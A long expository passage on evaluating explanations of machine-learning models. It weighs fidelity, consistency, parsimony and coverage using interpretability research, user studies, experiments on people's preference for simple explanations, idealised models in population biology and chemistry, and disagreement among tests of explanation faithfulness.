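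It looks odd that accuracy isn't one of the three. But they define accuracy as fit to the data that researchers used to build the explanation, and fruitfulness as fit to new data, so fidelity to new cases is still among the most important virtues. Accuracy also helps to determine whether an explanation is hard to vary. They call an explanation E hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

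log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

SAEs do only moderately well on this virtue because some of their features have little effect on the model's output, so researchers could change them freely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also think that counting active features is a poor measure of simplicity. An SAE with a larger dictionary can use fewer features at a time, but each one then takes more bits to identify. Picking one feature from 1,024 takes 10 bits, and picking one from a million takes about 20. They report that replacing the count with description length avoids splitting features unnecessarily and gives a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

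They find that circuits do well on accuracy but badly on unification, the ability to connect different phenomena. Each circuit usually covers one task, and researchers rarely count it in an explanation's favour that its parts also explain something else. Like rule C in the bank example, most circuits are accurate but narrow.

### Ordinary behaviour and rare harm

Someone who wants to predict what GPT-2 small will normally do with two names doesn't need a circuit. The one-sentence rule "output the name that occurs only once" is enough, because the model gives that name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' test sentences. The rule leaves out the backup heads, but this user doesn't need to know about them.

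The same rule is much less useful for finding unusual failures. Wang and colleagues used their understanding of the circuit to write passages in which both names occur twice. In one example, John and Mary visit a shop, Mary enjoys her day, and the model has to name the person John then hands some milk to. The rule gives no answer for these passages, because no name occurs only once. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. Even the full circuit doesn't explain the failures completely, since some heads behave in a way that wasn't seen with the original sentences.

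Rao's two measures of error separate these uses. Expected error is the average disagreement between explanation and model over the inputs people normally supply. Worst-case error is the largest disagreement on any input. A low worst-case error guarantees a low expected error, but the reverse is not true. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million prompts a day and a short explanation predicts its behaviour correctly for 99.9999% of them. The explanation is excellent for most purposes, but it fails for 100 prompts a day, which could include the only ones on which the chatbot helps somebody build a weapon.

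Testing more ordinary prompts may not reveal the problem. Random tests made Wang and colleagues' circuit look complete, and only a deliberate search for failures showed that it wasn't. Suzuki and Wang's advice to explain only the parts that matter for an application is also of limited use to someone looking for unknown dangers, who can't tell in advance which parts matter.

Partial explanations can help to find harmful behaviour, since one clear case is enough. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, says it uses plain-language accounts of its models' inner workings to detect unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a research team's decision to judge its work by tasks it can test on today's models. An incomplete explanation can do well by that standard. But if the explanation shows no harmful behaviour, there may still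 be some in the part it leaves out.

Ruling out harm doesn't require a complete explanation of the model. An engineer can prove that a lift's doors stay shut between floors without explaining its motor. An explanation that rules out harm must hold on every input, but only for the property in question, even if this makes it long.

Researchers seek such guarantees with a method called compact proofs, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe as turning an explanation of a network into a proof that its performance can't fall below some level. A better explanation gives a higher guaranteed level or a proof that takes less computing, but these two goals conflict. The most exact proof runs the model on every input. For prompts of only ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000, that would mean about 10⁴⁷ runs. Shorter proofs require understanding the mechanism, and nobody yet knows how to make them informative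 for much larger models.

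## What people need from explanations in different uses: surveys and task tests

So far, the claim that different uses need different explanations has rested mostly on plausible guesses about what an auditor, a refused applicant or a safety researcher wants. Some researchers have checked such guesses by asking people which properties of an explanation matter to them. Others have given people different explanations and measured how well they performed a task.

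### Twelve criteria and six uses

Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), surveyed 35 experts on XAI and 32 people who owned investments. Both groups rated the importance of twelve criteria that an explanation might meet. Five of them correspond to the four desiderata:

- faithfulness, which is fidelity
- stability, and coherence with what the user already knows, which both belong to consistency
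- compactness, which is parsimony
- completeness, which is roughly coverage

The match for completeness is loose because people were told that a complete explanation either covers everything the model uses or helps them understand many of its outputs. A high rating could mean that they wanted either one.

The other seven criteria are whether an explanation is easy to understand (comprehensibility), shows how certain the model is, states its own limits (translucence), responds to follow-up questions (interactivity), helps people decide what to do, gives them new information, and suits their preferences (personalisation).

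Each expert considered one of five domains: investment advice, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis or the risk that an offender will reoffend. They imagined somebody using a model in that domain for six purposes and rated all twelve criteria from 1 to 5 for each purpose. Two experts had never developed a model, so they skipped the questions about improving one. The investors received some training in what the criteria meant, then rated them only for investment advice and for five of the six purposes.

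These are the average ratings of both groups together, except that only experts rated improving the model:

| Use | Faithfulness | Stability | Completeness | Compactness | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the model | 4.61 | 4.27 | 3.67 | 3.42 | 3.94 |
| Assessing its capabilities | 4.10 | 4.06 | 3.45 | 3.58 | 4.24 |
| Making a decision with its help | 4.22 | 3.88 | 3.34 | 3.09 | 4.07 |
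| Adjusting how it works | 4.31 | 4.09 | 3.76 | 3.06 | 3.72 |
| Auditing | 4.66 | 3.97 | 4.28 | 2.84 | 3.60 |

The sixth use was learning about the domain, such as what makes an investment succeed. Stability came first at 4.27, just ahead of faithfulness at 4.24 and comprehensibility at 4.19. This fits the earlier example of the researcher studying default.

Priorities differed most between auditing a system and assessing its capabilities. For auditing, faithfulness ranked first, completeness third and compactness second from last. For assessing capabilities, which people might do when they first try a system, comprehensibility tied for first and completeness ranked second from last. One expert thought that leaving out some details could help newcomers.

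Respondents rated completeness above compactness for every use except assessing capabilities. That exception comes entirely from the experts, who rated compactness 4.00 and completeness 3.23. The investors, who might use such a system, preferred the fuller explanation, rating compactness 3.12 and completeness 3.69.

### How much the order varied

The experts ordered the criteria differently for different uses (p = 0.038, meaning that chance alone would produce differences this large about 4% of the time). Average ratings did not differ detectably between domains (p = 0.371), and Liao and colleagues also found no significant evidence that the domain changed the order.

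This is weak evidence that the domain doesn't matter. Each expert saw only one domain, so about seven people rated each, and groups that small would reliably show only a large difference. All five domains also involve high-stakes decisions that a person makes with a model's help. A survey that included music recommendations might have found more variation. Lenders also have legal duties to give reasons, whatever experts think applicants need.

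The survey also gives some support to a partly fixed order, since always putting fidelity first and parsimony last would match its ratings most of the time. Faithfulness had the highest average over all uses, at 4.31, and was the only criterion not detectably behind the leader for any use. Among the five criteria that correspond to the four desiderata, it came first for every use except learning about a domain, where it trailed stability by 0.03. Compactness averaged 3.22, and only novelty was lower.

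But a rating of importance doesn't measure what a person would give up. Even the low ratings for compactness are hard to interpret, because people might not value short explanations or might have imagined ones that were already short enough.

Translucence (4.27) and showing the model's uncertainty (4.20) ranked second and third overall, ahead of stability (4.05). Neither is one of the four desiderata, and Liao and colleagues point out that few XAI methods provide them. A ranking of only fidelity, consistency, parsimony and coverage therefore omits two things that both groups said they wanted for almost every use.

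### What happens if the ratings become weights

Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings to inform the weights in a weighted sum, with different weights for each use. The bank's four explanations show how this could go wrong. Suppose the bank wants an explanation for an auditor and sets its weights in proportion to the auditing ratings for faithfulness, completeness, compactness and stability. The weights are then 0.30 for fidelity, 0.27 for coverage, 0.18 for parsimony and 0.25 for consistency.

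D, the single credit-score cut-off, has the highest total at 0.92, followed by the 12-condition tree at 0.82 and the full rule list at 0.69. But D gives the wrong decision for 220 applicants in 1,000 and would hide any unlawful rule. D also has the highest total under the ratings for assessing capabilities, even though they put the criteria in a different order.

This happens because people mostly used the upper part of the scale, which makes the weights nearly equal, and D also won when the weights were exactly equal. Counting a rating of 1 as zero importance doesn't change the winner. So a survey can show that the order of importance varies with the use without giving a reason to choose a different explanation. To find out whether the choice should depend on the use, the researchers would have to ask about specific trade-offs, such as how many extra conditions an auditor would read to avoid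 100 wrong decisions.

The sample is another reason for caution. Liao and colleagues contacted 25 researchers and asked them to pass the survey on, so the experts may share the views of a fairly small circle. The investors came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The two groups rated some criteria differently overall (p = 0.002). For adjusting how a system works, the investors rated personalisation 4.09 and the experts rated it 2.94. For making decisions, the experts rated interactivity highest at 4.29, while the investors rated it 3.81. The groups may differ partly because the investors rated only one of the five domains, but experts may also misjudge what users want.

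Both groups were also imagining their needs, since nobody had to audit or adjust anything. Liao and colleagues accept that people's opinions may not match how they would behave.

### Two lists from a seminar

Stumpf and colleagues report that participants in the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar started from Liao and colleagues' criteria and found them too technical. The participants wanted to add measures of the people using the explanations, such as how well they understand the system, how much they trust it and how well they perform with it. They then discussed which criteria matter for particular uses.

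When the goal is to improve a model, their main test is whether the person and the model perform better together. The explanation should be stable, faithful, understandable, clear about where it stops holding, and useful for deciding what to change. They consider the satisfaction of the system's eventual users less relevant here. They also point out that a fair experiment needs a second group that works without explanations. Measuring the model before and after someone improves it is not enough, because an expert might have made the same improvements without any explanation.

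Auditors want faithful, stable explanations that cover as many cases as possible. They should actually understand the system and report trusting it. How well a person performs with the system doesn't matter for this use. Auditors mostly need explanations of the whole model, though an explanation of a single case can reveal a problem.

Parsimony is on neither list, which agrees with the survey's low ratings for compactness. But the seminar treats auditing and assessing capabilities as one use, while their ratings differ more than those of any other two uses in the survey. An auditor checking a hiring model for discrimination and a manager trying it for the first time are both assessing what it can do, but the auditor can spend weeks on it and the manager may have ten minutes. The seminar is right to combine the two if "use" means the question a person wants to answer, but not if it also includes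 the time available.

The seminar's lists come from discussion, so they are opinions too. But the participants recommend measuring understanding in two ways, by asking people how well they understand a system and by testing them on it. People who overestimate their understanding may rely on a system too much, and those who underestimate it may not use it enough.

### Whether completeness matters more than soundness

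The music recommendation study mentioned at the start used both kinds of measure. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, built a program that chose songs in two stages. It first found 15 listeners with similar tastes and picked artists they played. Then 100 decision trees voted on each song by those artists, using features such as tempo and loudness.

Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight songs that a program recommended. They received paper sheets explaining the choices, and after each song a researcher asked them why they thought the program had chosen it.

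The sheets differed in soundness, which is how truthful each part of an explanation is. The soundest version showed four of the 100 real trees. A less sound version showed one tree that imitated all 100, and the least sound gave a rule about a single feature. The sheets also differed in completeness, which is how much of the program they described. The least complete version showed five of the 15 similar listeners, while the most complete showed all 15, along with the program's confidence in each song and a flow chart of the whole process.

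Kulesza and colleagues scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10, based on the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones. They compared four groups:

| Soundness | Completeness | Understanding | Trust and effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores | Most trust |
| Low | High | Second-best average | Least trust, but best perceived value for the effort |
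| Medium | Medium | Mostly among the lowest scores | Poor perceived value |
| High | Low | Among the worst | Poor perceived value and many requests for clarification |

People given the fullest version understood the most, although the researchers had expected it to overwhelm them and the medium version to be the best compromise. This is evidence against putting parsimony first, at least for people who spend up to two hours with a researcher.

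Based on these results, they advise designers to keep both soundness and completeness high, and to cut soundness before completeness if users then find the explanations too much trouble. They also found a risk in cutting soundness too far. One person with the single-feature version couldn't see why the program kept mentioning only loudness, and the three lowest trust ratings all came from the group using that version.

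A person's opinion of an explanation can also differ from what they learn from it. People in that group thought their explanations were the most worthwhile for the effort, but on average they understood less than people who got the soundest and most complete explanations.

The study is too small to settle the question. Each group had only four or five members, so one unusually attentive person could change a group's average. The soundest sheets were also the most complicated, since four trees with several features each take longer to read than one rule about loudness. Low soundness may therefore have done little harm partly because the less sound sheets were quicker to read. The flow chart, which only the two most complete versions included, directly described a process that counted towards people's scores.

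The result is also weaker evidence about coverage than it may seem. Sokol and Flach, who cite it, use "completeness" to mean coverage, but Kulesza and colleagues treated soundness and completeness as two sides of fidelity. The flow chart made the explanation a fuller account of the same program. Someone who puts fidelity first could accept the advice and conclude only that, within fidelity, leaving things out is worse than simplifying them.

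Even a faithful and complete explanation didn't prevent false beliefs about the model. Every participant received a sheet listing all the features the program used, yet each at some point assumed that the program used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. One person had read the list several times before asking whether the program considered lyrics. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues argue in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* that explanations should be designed with such mistakes in mind, and they propose pairing explanations to prevent them.

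### The reply that this depends on the domain

As mentioned at the start, Malin Eiband and colleagues replied that the right choice depends on the domain. A separate paper, *Normative vs Pragmatic* (Eiband, Schneider and Buschek, 2018), describes two reasons for explaining a system, and these reasons could lead to different choices.

If people have a right to an explanation, it should describe the system as fully as possible. It could be on a separate help page, which many people might never read. If the aim is to help people use the system well, the explanation should be brief, appear where they are working and concern the recommendation in front of them. In the music example, this could be a line under a song, such as "Listeners with similar tastes play this artist", with a link to the flow chart.

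This distinction depends more on why someone gives an explanation than on the domain, because both reasons can apply to the same music service or bank. Eiband and colleagues say that designers can combine the two approaches, with the right to an explanation as a minimum standard. They don't test either approach on users, so they offer a reason to doubt a general rule but no evidence of how often the rule fails.

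Since the Court of Justice's ruling on the GDPR, a thorough help page that nobody can follow would not be enough when people have a right to an explanation. Their account also needs updating here, because they suggested that such an explanation need not be easy to use as long as it is available and thorough.

### Testing one property at a time

Kulesza and colleagues varied the length of their explanations along with their soundness. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* separates fidelity, stability and parsimony more carefully. The researchers built four kinds of feature attribution. The first was as faithful as possible. The second had to be short, so some features got a score of zero. The third had to be stable, so the scores were the same in every case. The fourth had to be both short and stable. The last three were each as faithful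 as their requirements allowed.

The short explanations follow a strict order of importance, with parsimony first and fidelity second. The experiment tests which order works best for each task.

The researchers first ran the tasks on simulated users, small decision trees trained on ten examples. Some could use a whole explanation. Others imitated people with limited attention and could use only the two largest scores when adding up the features' effects. The researchers tried 18 combinations of task, model and simulated user, and chose four for which the simulations predicted clear differences between explanations.

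They then recruited 287 people online, of whom 156 passed a check that they understood the instructions. These people treated fictional aliens, so nobody could rely on medical knowledge. Each person did one task with one kind of explanation, studied ten examples with the correct answers and then answered 30 questions. A typical group had about ten members.

| Task | Best for simulated users | Results for real people |
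|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a doctor used a forbidden trait | Most faithful | The same, against each alternative (p < 0.01) |
| Decide whether a changed measurement raises or lowers a risk score | Stable | Stable beat short (p < 0.01), but the other predictions held only for the better-scoring half |
| Predict whether the model calls an alien healthy | Most faithful and short, about equally | Most faithful beat short-and-stable (p = 0.01), with no detectable benefit from short |
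| The same prediction under time pressure | Short | No detectable differences overall, but short beat most faithful in the better-scoring half (p < 0.01) |

In the task with the forbidden trait, which resembles an audit, the model often relied on that trait only slightly. A short explanation could score such a small influence as zero, and the user would wrongly conclude that the doctor hadn't used the trait. The bank's tree could hide its postcode rule in the same way. This result supports the survey's ratings for auditing, which were high for faithfulness and low for compactness.

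The task with the changed measurement is like a refused applicant's question about what would happen if she earned more. Suppose a risk score generally rises with pulse rate but has small dips along the way. If one of those dips is at the lowest pulse rates, the most faithful attribution there shows that a higher pulse lowers the risk, which is true only of a tiny increase. The stable attribution leaves out the dips and shows the general trend, so it helps more with a large change.

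A defender of fidelity could reasonably reply that the stable explanation is more faithful for questions about large changes. But then nobody can measure an explanation's fidelity until they know what the user will ask. The researchers measured fidelity close to the case in question.

Stability may also have helped because an explanation that never changes is easier to ignore. Some people with stable explanations did well by ignoring them and working out the pattern from the ten examples, and they did this more often than people with the other kinds. A higher score therefore doesn't always mean that people learned from the explanation.

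The time pressure result could help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether shorter explanations help people predict a model's output. To make a prediction from a feature attribution, a person multiplies each score by the applicant's (or alien's) value for that feature and adds the results, which takes longer with more features. People with plenty of time can use them all, but two may be better for people in a hurry. If so, the best order of priorities can change with the time available, even when the question, the model and the person stay the same.

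The evidence for it is thin, though. The simulations predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations, but only 7 appeared among all the participants, and 13 among the better-scoring half of each group. The researchers think many of the others never worked out how to use the explanations. The scores support this, since some people got nearly all 30 answers right while others got about 15, as if guessing. But the better half is only about five people per group, selected by the result the study measures. No real difference was the reverse of a predicted one.

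The researchers also chose models that would make the desired properties conflict, and selected many of the questions because the simulations suggested they would show a difference. This is a sensible way to test whether the properties can matter, but it doesn't show how often they do in practice.

### Whether simple tasks predict real ones

Tests like these may be a poor guide to real work. Liao and colleagues cite a study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, which found that people's ability to predict a model's outputs only weakly indicates whether explanations help them in real tasks. Two of the tasks with aliens come close to testing this ability.

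In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) repeated a study of fraud detection in online shopping after removing some assumptions that made the original unlike the real job. The original had suggested that explanations were useful, but the new study found no evidence that any of the methods it tested helped.

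If explanations don't improve people's decisions in a particular job, people will perform no differently with a short explanation than with a faithful one, so their performance can't be used to rank these properties by usefulness. The ranking would then have to be based on something else, such as the law or the users' right to an accurate account.

### How much probability people give up for simplicity

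In the survey, people gave compactness one of the lowest ratings, but experiments in which people choose between explanations give a different impression. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked people to diagnose aliens with two symptoms. The symptoms could come from one disease that caused both or from two diseases that caused one each. Lombrozo measured simplicity by the number of causes, so the single disease was the simpler explanation.

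All else being equal, people preferred simpler explanations and more probable ones. Lombrozo then set these preferences against each other by telling people how common each disease was. People typically didn't choose the two-disease explanation until it was about four times as probable as the single-disease one.

Suppose 1% of patients have the disease that causes both symptoms. The other two diseases occur independently, one in 20% of patients and the other in 15%. About 3% of patients have both, so the pair is three times as likely as the single disease. Most people in Lombrozo's experiments would still choose the single disease, and a doctor who did so would be wrong about three times in four.

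Lombrozo thinks people use simplicity as evidence of how probable an explanation is. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) describe one way this could work. People may assume that diseases are rare, so having one is usually more likely than having two. That is often a good guess, and it resembles the Bayesian argument that simpler theories can deserve a higher prior. It is a mistake when people already have figures that favour the more complex explanation. In a further experiment, people gave up their preference for the simpler explanation when the figures clearly favoured the complex one, so they weren't simply choosing what they liked regardless of the truth.

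People's preference for simple explanations can also leave them with less accurate beliefs. Lombrozo found that people who chose a simple but unlikely explanation went on to overestimate how common its cause was.

This is a problem for any test that asks people which explanation they prefer. If a bank showed customers two explanations of a refusal, one giving a single reason and the other giving two, many might choose the first even if the second were more accurate. The bank would learn that people like parsimony, but it wouldn't learn which explanation helps them get a loan. The comparison isn't exact, because Lombrozo's participants judged what had caused some symptoms, while the bank's customers would judge an account of a model. But the customers would have less information than the participants did, since nobody would tell them how probable each account is.

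The preference for simplicity also varies with how causes and effects are arranged. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults each read a simple and a complex explanation. They preferred the simple one most strongly when either one cause or two separate causes could explain two independent effects, as in the alien diagnoses. The preference was modest when either one cause or two causes together could produce a single effect. In a third arrangement, people preferred the complex explanation.

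People may also count causes differently from the parsimony measures used for computer models. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* distinguishes between counting all the causes in an explanation and counting only those that the explanation leaves unexplained. Suppose a freezer and a clock both stop overnight. One explanation is that a storm caused a power cut. Another is that the freezer's motor failed and the clock's battery died. Both explanations have two causes, but the first leaves only the storm unexplained. Earlier experiments found that people favour explanations with fewer unexplained causes. A bank that measures parsimony by counting conditions could therefore shorten an explanation without making it more appealing to its customers.

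## Deliberately inaccurate models: whether fidelity must always come first

The argument for putting fidelity first is strong, even though people like simple explanations. Suppose an applicant receives a letter saying she was refused because of her debts, when the model actually refused her because of her postcode. The letter may be a good explanation of a decision that some other model would have made, but it doesn't explain the one she received. It is no better for being short, matching common sense or staying the same after the model is retrained.

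A false explanation can also do more harm than no explanation. Subhash and colleagues point out that people draw further conclusions from an explanation and act on them. This applicant might spend a year paying off her debts and be refused again.

### Leaving things out and making things up

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes omission from falsehood. It uses this distinction to answer the objection that nobody really puts fidelity first, since every readable explanation leaves something out.

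They propose "explanatory AI", systems that tell people why a recommendation makes sense in their work instead of how an algorithm reached it. They interviewed six AI experts and studied six nursing staff in German home care, none of whom expressed any wish to know how an algorithm worked. Yet they treat fidelity, factual truth and agreement with professional knowledge as three separate requirements, and call all of them "non-negotiable as criticality rises", meaning as mistakes become more serious. The stakes change only how much detail a system may leave out and how strictly somebody must check the rest.

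Meske and colleagues' test for an explanation is "not how much is said but whether what is said holds". They argue that leaving out a minor factor makes an explanation less complete but not less faithful, provided that the rest is true. They also accept a rougher version if it keeps whatever matters for the decision and is clearly described as approximate, but they never accept giving a reason that the model didn't use.

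This makes it much easier to put fidelity first. The bank's 12-condition tree no longer automatically loses to the full list of 400, because the bank can truthfully present the tree as an approximation that matches the model for 90% of applicants. If both explanations count as fully faithful, they tie on fidelity, and parsimony can decide between them.

The sentence "The model considered all the information in your application" is also true, but it is empty. If fidelity only rules out false statements, it can't rule out this one, and ruling it out was one of the best reasons for putting fidelity first.

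True statements can also mislead. Suppose a system recommends a new dose of a medicine, and an attribution assigns 0.15 to kidney function and 0.12 to the patient's age. A nurse who reads only that the system used kidney function will probably assume that age hardly mattered. Meske and colleagues know that people read more into a clear explanation than it contains, and they let experts and the organisation using the system decide which factors an explanation must always mention. That is sensible, but the experts will have to consider what nurses do with the explanation, which they can't learn from a rule against false statements.

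### Three ways to simplify nature

Science is a harder test, because scientists often use models they know to be false to explain things. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, began by imagining a model that copied a community of living things in full. It might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. The computers of the time couldn't have solved the equations, and a symbolic solution would have meant nothing to anybody. Computers have improved greatly since then, but that doesn't help with the measurements or make the solution easier to understand.

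Biologists want a model to be general, realistic and precise, but Levins held that they can't maximise all three at once. Generality is close to coverage. Realism, meaning how well the model reflects the real causes, is one kind of fidelity. Precision is how exact the predictions are. An imprecise prediction, such as "between 5 and 500 fish", may well be correct.

He described three strategies:

- **Give up generality.** Many fishery biologists measure what matters to one species in the short term and make exact predictions about it.
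- **Give up realism.** Physicists who move into biology tend to write general equations with exact solutions, even though the assumptions are plainly wrong.
- **Give up precision.** Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur assumed only that, say, a curve rises or falls, and predicted only that one quantity would be larger than another.

Someone who puts fidelity first can accept the fishery biologists' strategy and Levins's own, but would have to forbid the physicists' strategy. It therefore matters whether biologists would lose anything by giving that strategy up.

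### Predators, prey and poison

Levins's example of an unrealistic model is the set of predator-prey equations named after the mathematician Vito Volterra. In their simplest form, with V prey and P predators, they are

rate of change of V = rV − aVP

rate of change of P = baVP − mP

Here r is the prey's growth rate, a is how readily a predator catches prey, b is the number of new predators per prey eaten, and m is the predators' death rate.

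Levins lists three things that such predator-prey equations leave out. They have no time lags, so a predator that eats today has young today. They leave out differences in physical condition, so hungry and well-fed predators hunt alike. They also leave out the effects of crowding within each species, so with a growth rate of 0.6 a month and no predators, 300 prey would become more than a billion billion in five years.

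The populations balance when V = m/(ba) and P = r/a. If r is 0.6, a is 0.02, b is 0.05 and m is 0.3, that means 300 prey and 30 predators. In this model the populations usually cycle, with these numbers as their averages. Suppose a farmer sprays a poison that kills both species at a rate of 0.1 a month. This lowers r to 0.5 and raises m to 0.4, so the new balance is 400 prey and 25 predators.

If the prey are pests, the poison has made the farmer's problem worse. Predators that die faster need more prey to keep up their numbers, while prey that multiply more slowly can support fewer predators. The model explains this surprising result in two lines, but it sets no limit on how many prey the environment can support, so the farmer might wonder whether to believe it.

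One way to find out is to correct some of the false assumptions and see whether the result still holds. In the second row below, the prey's growth slows as they approach a limit of 1,000. In the third, the prey have no limit, but each predator adds 0.04 to the predators' death rate, as if they fought over territory.

| Model | Without poison | With poison | Prey per predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crowding | 300 prey, 30 predators | 400 prey, 25 predators | 10, rising to 16 |
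| Crowded prey | 300 prey, 21 predators | 400 prey, 13 predators | 14, rising to 31 |
| Crowded predators | 1,500 prey, 30 predators | 1,400 prey, 25 predators | 50, rising to 56 |

The number of prey rises in two of the models but falls in the third, so the farmer shouldn't count on more pests. The number of prey per predator, however, rises in all three. This is the Volterra Principle, and *The Robust Volterra Principle* (Weisberg and Reisman, 2008) calls it a striking example of a result checked across several idealised models.

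Levins called a result that survives such changes a robust theorem, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He also gave an example of a result that isn't robust. In one standard model, a fast-breeding species has a smaller average population than a slow-breeding one, because it also declines faster whenever it exceeds its limit. Adding predators that eat a fixed share of the animals can reverse this result. With a limit of 1,000 and predation losses of 0.1 a month, a species with a monthly growth rate of 0.2 settles at 500, and one with a rate of 0.5 settles at 800.

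False models could also agree because they share a mistake. None of the three models above has a time lag, so their agreement doesn't show what time lags would do. Räz argues in *The Volterra Principle Generalized* that the predator-prey models behind the principle are cases of one general model, not independent models. That is certainly true of the three in the table, since a single pair of equations with both kinds of crowding includes them all. In that pair, the poison raises the number of prey per predator however strong the crowding is, as long as both species survive. The farmer therefore has one result with weaker assumptions, which is still worth having but isn't the same as agreement among three independent models.

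### Whether scientists have to choose

Biologists would have no excuse for false assumptions if their models could be general, realistic and precise at once. In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Orzack and Sober (1993) criticized the idea that biologists must choose among these properties, arguing that the three can't always vary independently.

Adding a limit to the prey's growth illustrates the problem, because it improves two of the properties without making the third worse. The new model is more general, since it includes the old one as the special case where the limit is infinite. It is also more realistic, and once somebody has measured the limit, its predictions are just as exact.

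*Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* defends Levins by arguing that his claim was about building models in practice, given nature's complexity and our own limits. One extra measurement is manageable, but hundreds are a burden, and biologists run out of time long before they run out of ways to improve a model. On this reading, Levins was right, as much because of biologists' limits as because of the models themselves.

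Matthewson and Weisberg, in *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building*, distinguish three kinds of trade-off. In a strict trade-off, increasing one property always reduces the other. In a weaker kind, the two can't both increase, but one may increase while the other stays the same. In the weakest kind, which they name after Levins, the two can't both be at their maximum.

They apply this to precision and generality. For example, the statement that a bird lays between two and six eggs can be narrowed to between three and five. This excludes some possible birds, so precision trades off strictly against the number of *possible* cases a model fits. But there may be no actual bird in the area that lays two eggs or six, so precision can increase without losing any *actual* cases, though it can't add any.

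Neither result concerns realism, so they don't show that fidelity ever has to be sacrificed. A biologist could always keep realism and give up generality or precision. The case against putting fidelity first must be that doing so gives up too much generality or precision, and how much is lost may vary. *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* adds another trade-off to Levins's list and concludes from three case studies that the best way to handle it depends heavily on the context.

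### False, or true of fewer things

A defender of fidelity can deny that idealised models are unfaithful. Levins compares them to a map. Countries that touch on the map touch in reality, and relative distances on the map match real ones. But the colours are arbitrary, and a microscope would show only the fibres of the paper. These limits don't make the map unfaithful, because it represents borders and distances accurately and its readers know not to rely on it for anything else.

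The ideal gas law can be read in the same way. It states that

pressure × volume = n × R × temperature

where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. The usual derivation treats molecules as points that take up no room and don't attract one another, both of which are false. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 25-litre container, the law gives a pressure of 1.00 bar, and van der Waals's equation, which allows for the molecules' size and attraction, gives 0.99. Squeeze the same gas into half a litre and the law gives 50 bar, against about 40 from van der Waals.

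At low pressure, the ideal gas law's false assumptions are part of what makes it a good explanation. Halving the volume doubles the pressure because the molecules hit the walls twice as often. This works for helium, nitrogen and carbon dioxide alike because the size of the molecules hardly matters when they are far apart. A complete record of every molecule's path would be more faithful, but a reader would struggle to learn this from it.

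Population genetics has a similar case. Levins notes that its founders, J. B. S. Haldane, Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright, assumed a constant environment although they knew that real environments vary. They wanted to know whether weak natural selection could account for evolution. If the strength of selection varies between 0.001 and 0.01, its effect will lie between the effects of those two constant values, so the variation made no difference to their question. By 1966 biologists were asking how species adapt to varied environments, and the same assumption would have removed what they wanted to explain.

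So "faithful to fewer things" is usually the better description, but it depends on readers knowing which things. "Molecules take up no room" is a false statement rather than an omission, and it fails Meske and colleagues' test unless the reader treats it as an approximation. Everybody learns the conventions of maps, but Levins says of models in population biology that it isn't always obvious when we are looking too closely. The simplest predator-prey model is faithful enough for a farmer who asks whether poison will help pests relative to their predators, but useless for predicting how many pests there will be.

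Chemistry is a harder case for anyone who thinks fidelity must come first. Levins's biologists simplified partly because they had to, but according to *Qualitative Theory and Chemical Explanation*, the chemist Roald Hoffmann and others recommend highly idealised models for understanding chemical phenomena even when models with more accurate predictions are available. A defender could reply that the accurate models fit the numbers better while the idealised ones represent the important causes better. But then there are two kinds of fidelity, and a chemist can't use "fidelity first" to choose between them.

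### Which fidelity comes first

The same problem arises with explanations of computer models, where researchers have many rival tests of fidelity. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, say that two tests disagree only if, for some model and input, they rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Two tests don't disagree just because one gives higher scores than the other or reports a tie.

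They then construct a case in which three well-known tests all disagree with one another. In terms of lending, suppose a model gives an applicant a score of 20 in favour of refusal, based on her debts, income, credit history and years in her job. A tester can replace any of these facts with a neutral value and see what happens to the score. Three attributions each put a different pair of facts at the top:

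| Top two facts | Score with only these two kept | Score with these two neutralised | Error in predicting single changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts and income | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Income and credit history | 7 | 5 | 25.5 |
| Credit history and years in job | 6 | 1 | 28 |

The sufficiency test keeps only the top facts, and a higher remaining score is better. Income and credit history score 7, so they rank above credit history and years in job, which score 6. The comprehensiveness test neutralises the top facts, and a lower remaining score is better. This reverses the order, because neutralising credit history and years in job reduces the score to 1, while neutralising income and credit history leaves a score of 5.

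The third test, infidelity, checks whether the attribution predicts how the score changes when one fact changes at a time. Neutralising debts alone lowers the score by 12, income by 3, credit history by 2 and years in job by 1. The attribution that ranks debts and income highest gives exactly those numbers, so its error is zero. Yet it comes last on both other tests. Debts matter a great deal in combination with the other facts, but debts and income alone produce almost no score.

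Shanklin and colleagues chose these numbers to produce the reversals, so the example shows that the tests can disagree but not how often they do. Their explanation of the disagreement is more important. They rewrite eight tests in a common form, with three choices in each: which changes to try, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They conclude that the tests measure different quantities, rather than one quantity with varying accuracy. All eight compare an explanation with the model's behaviour, but they rely on different interpretations of it. For example, a list of two facts could mean that the refusal depended on them or that they were enough to produce it, and the list doesn't specify which.

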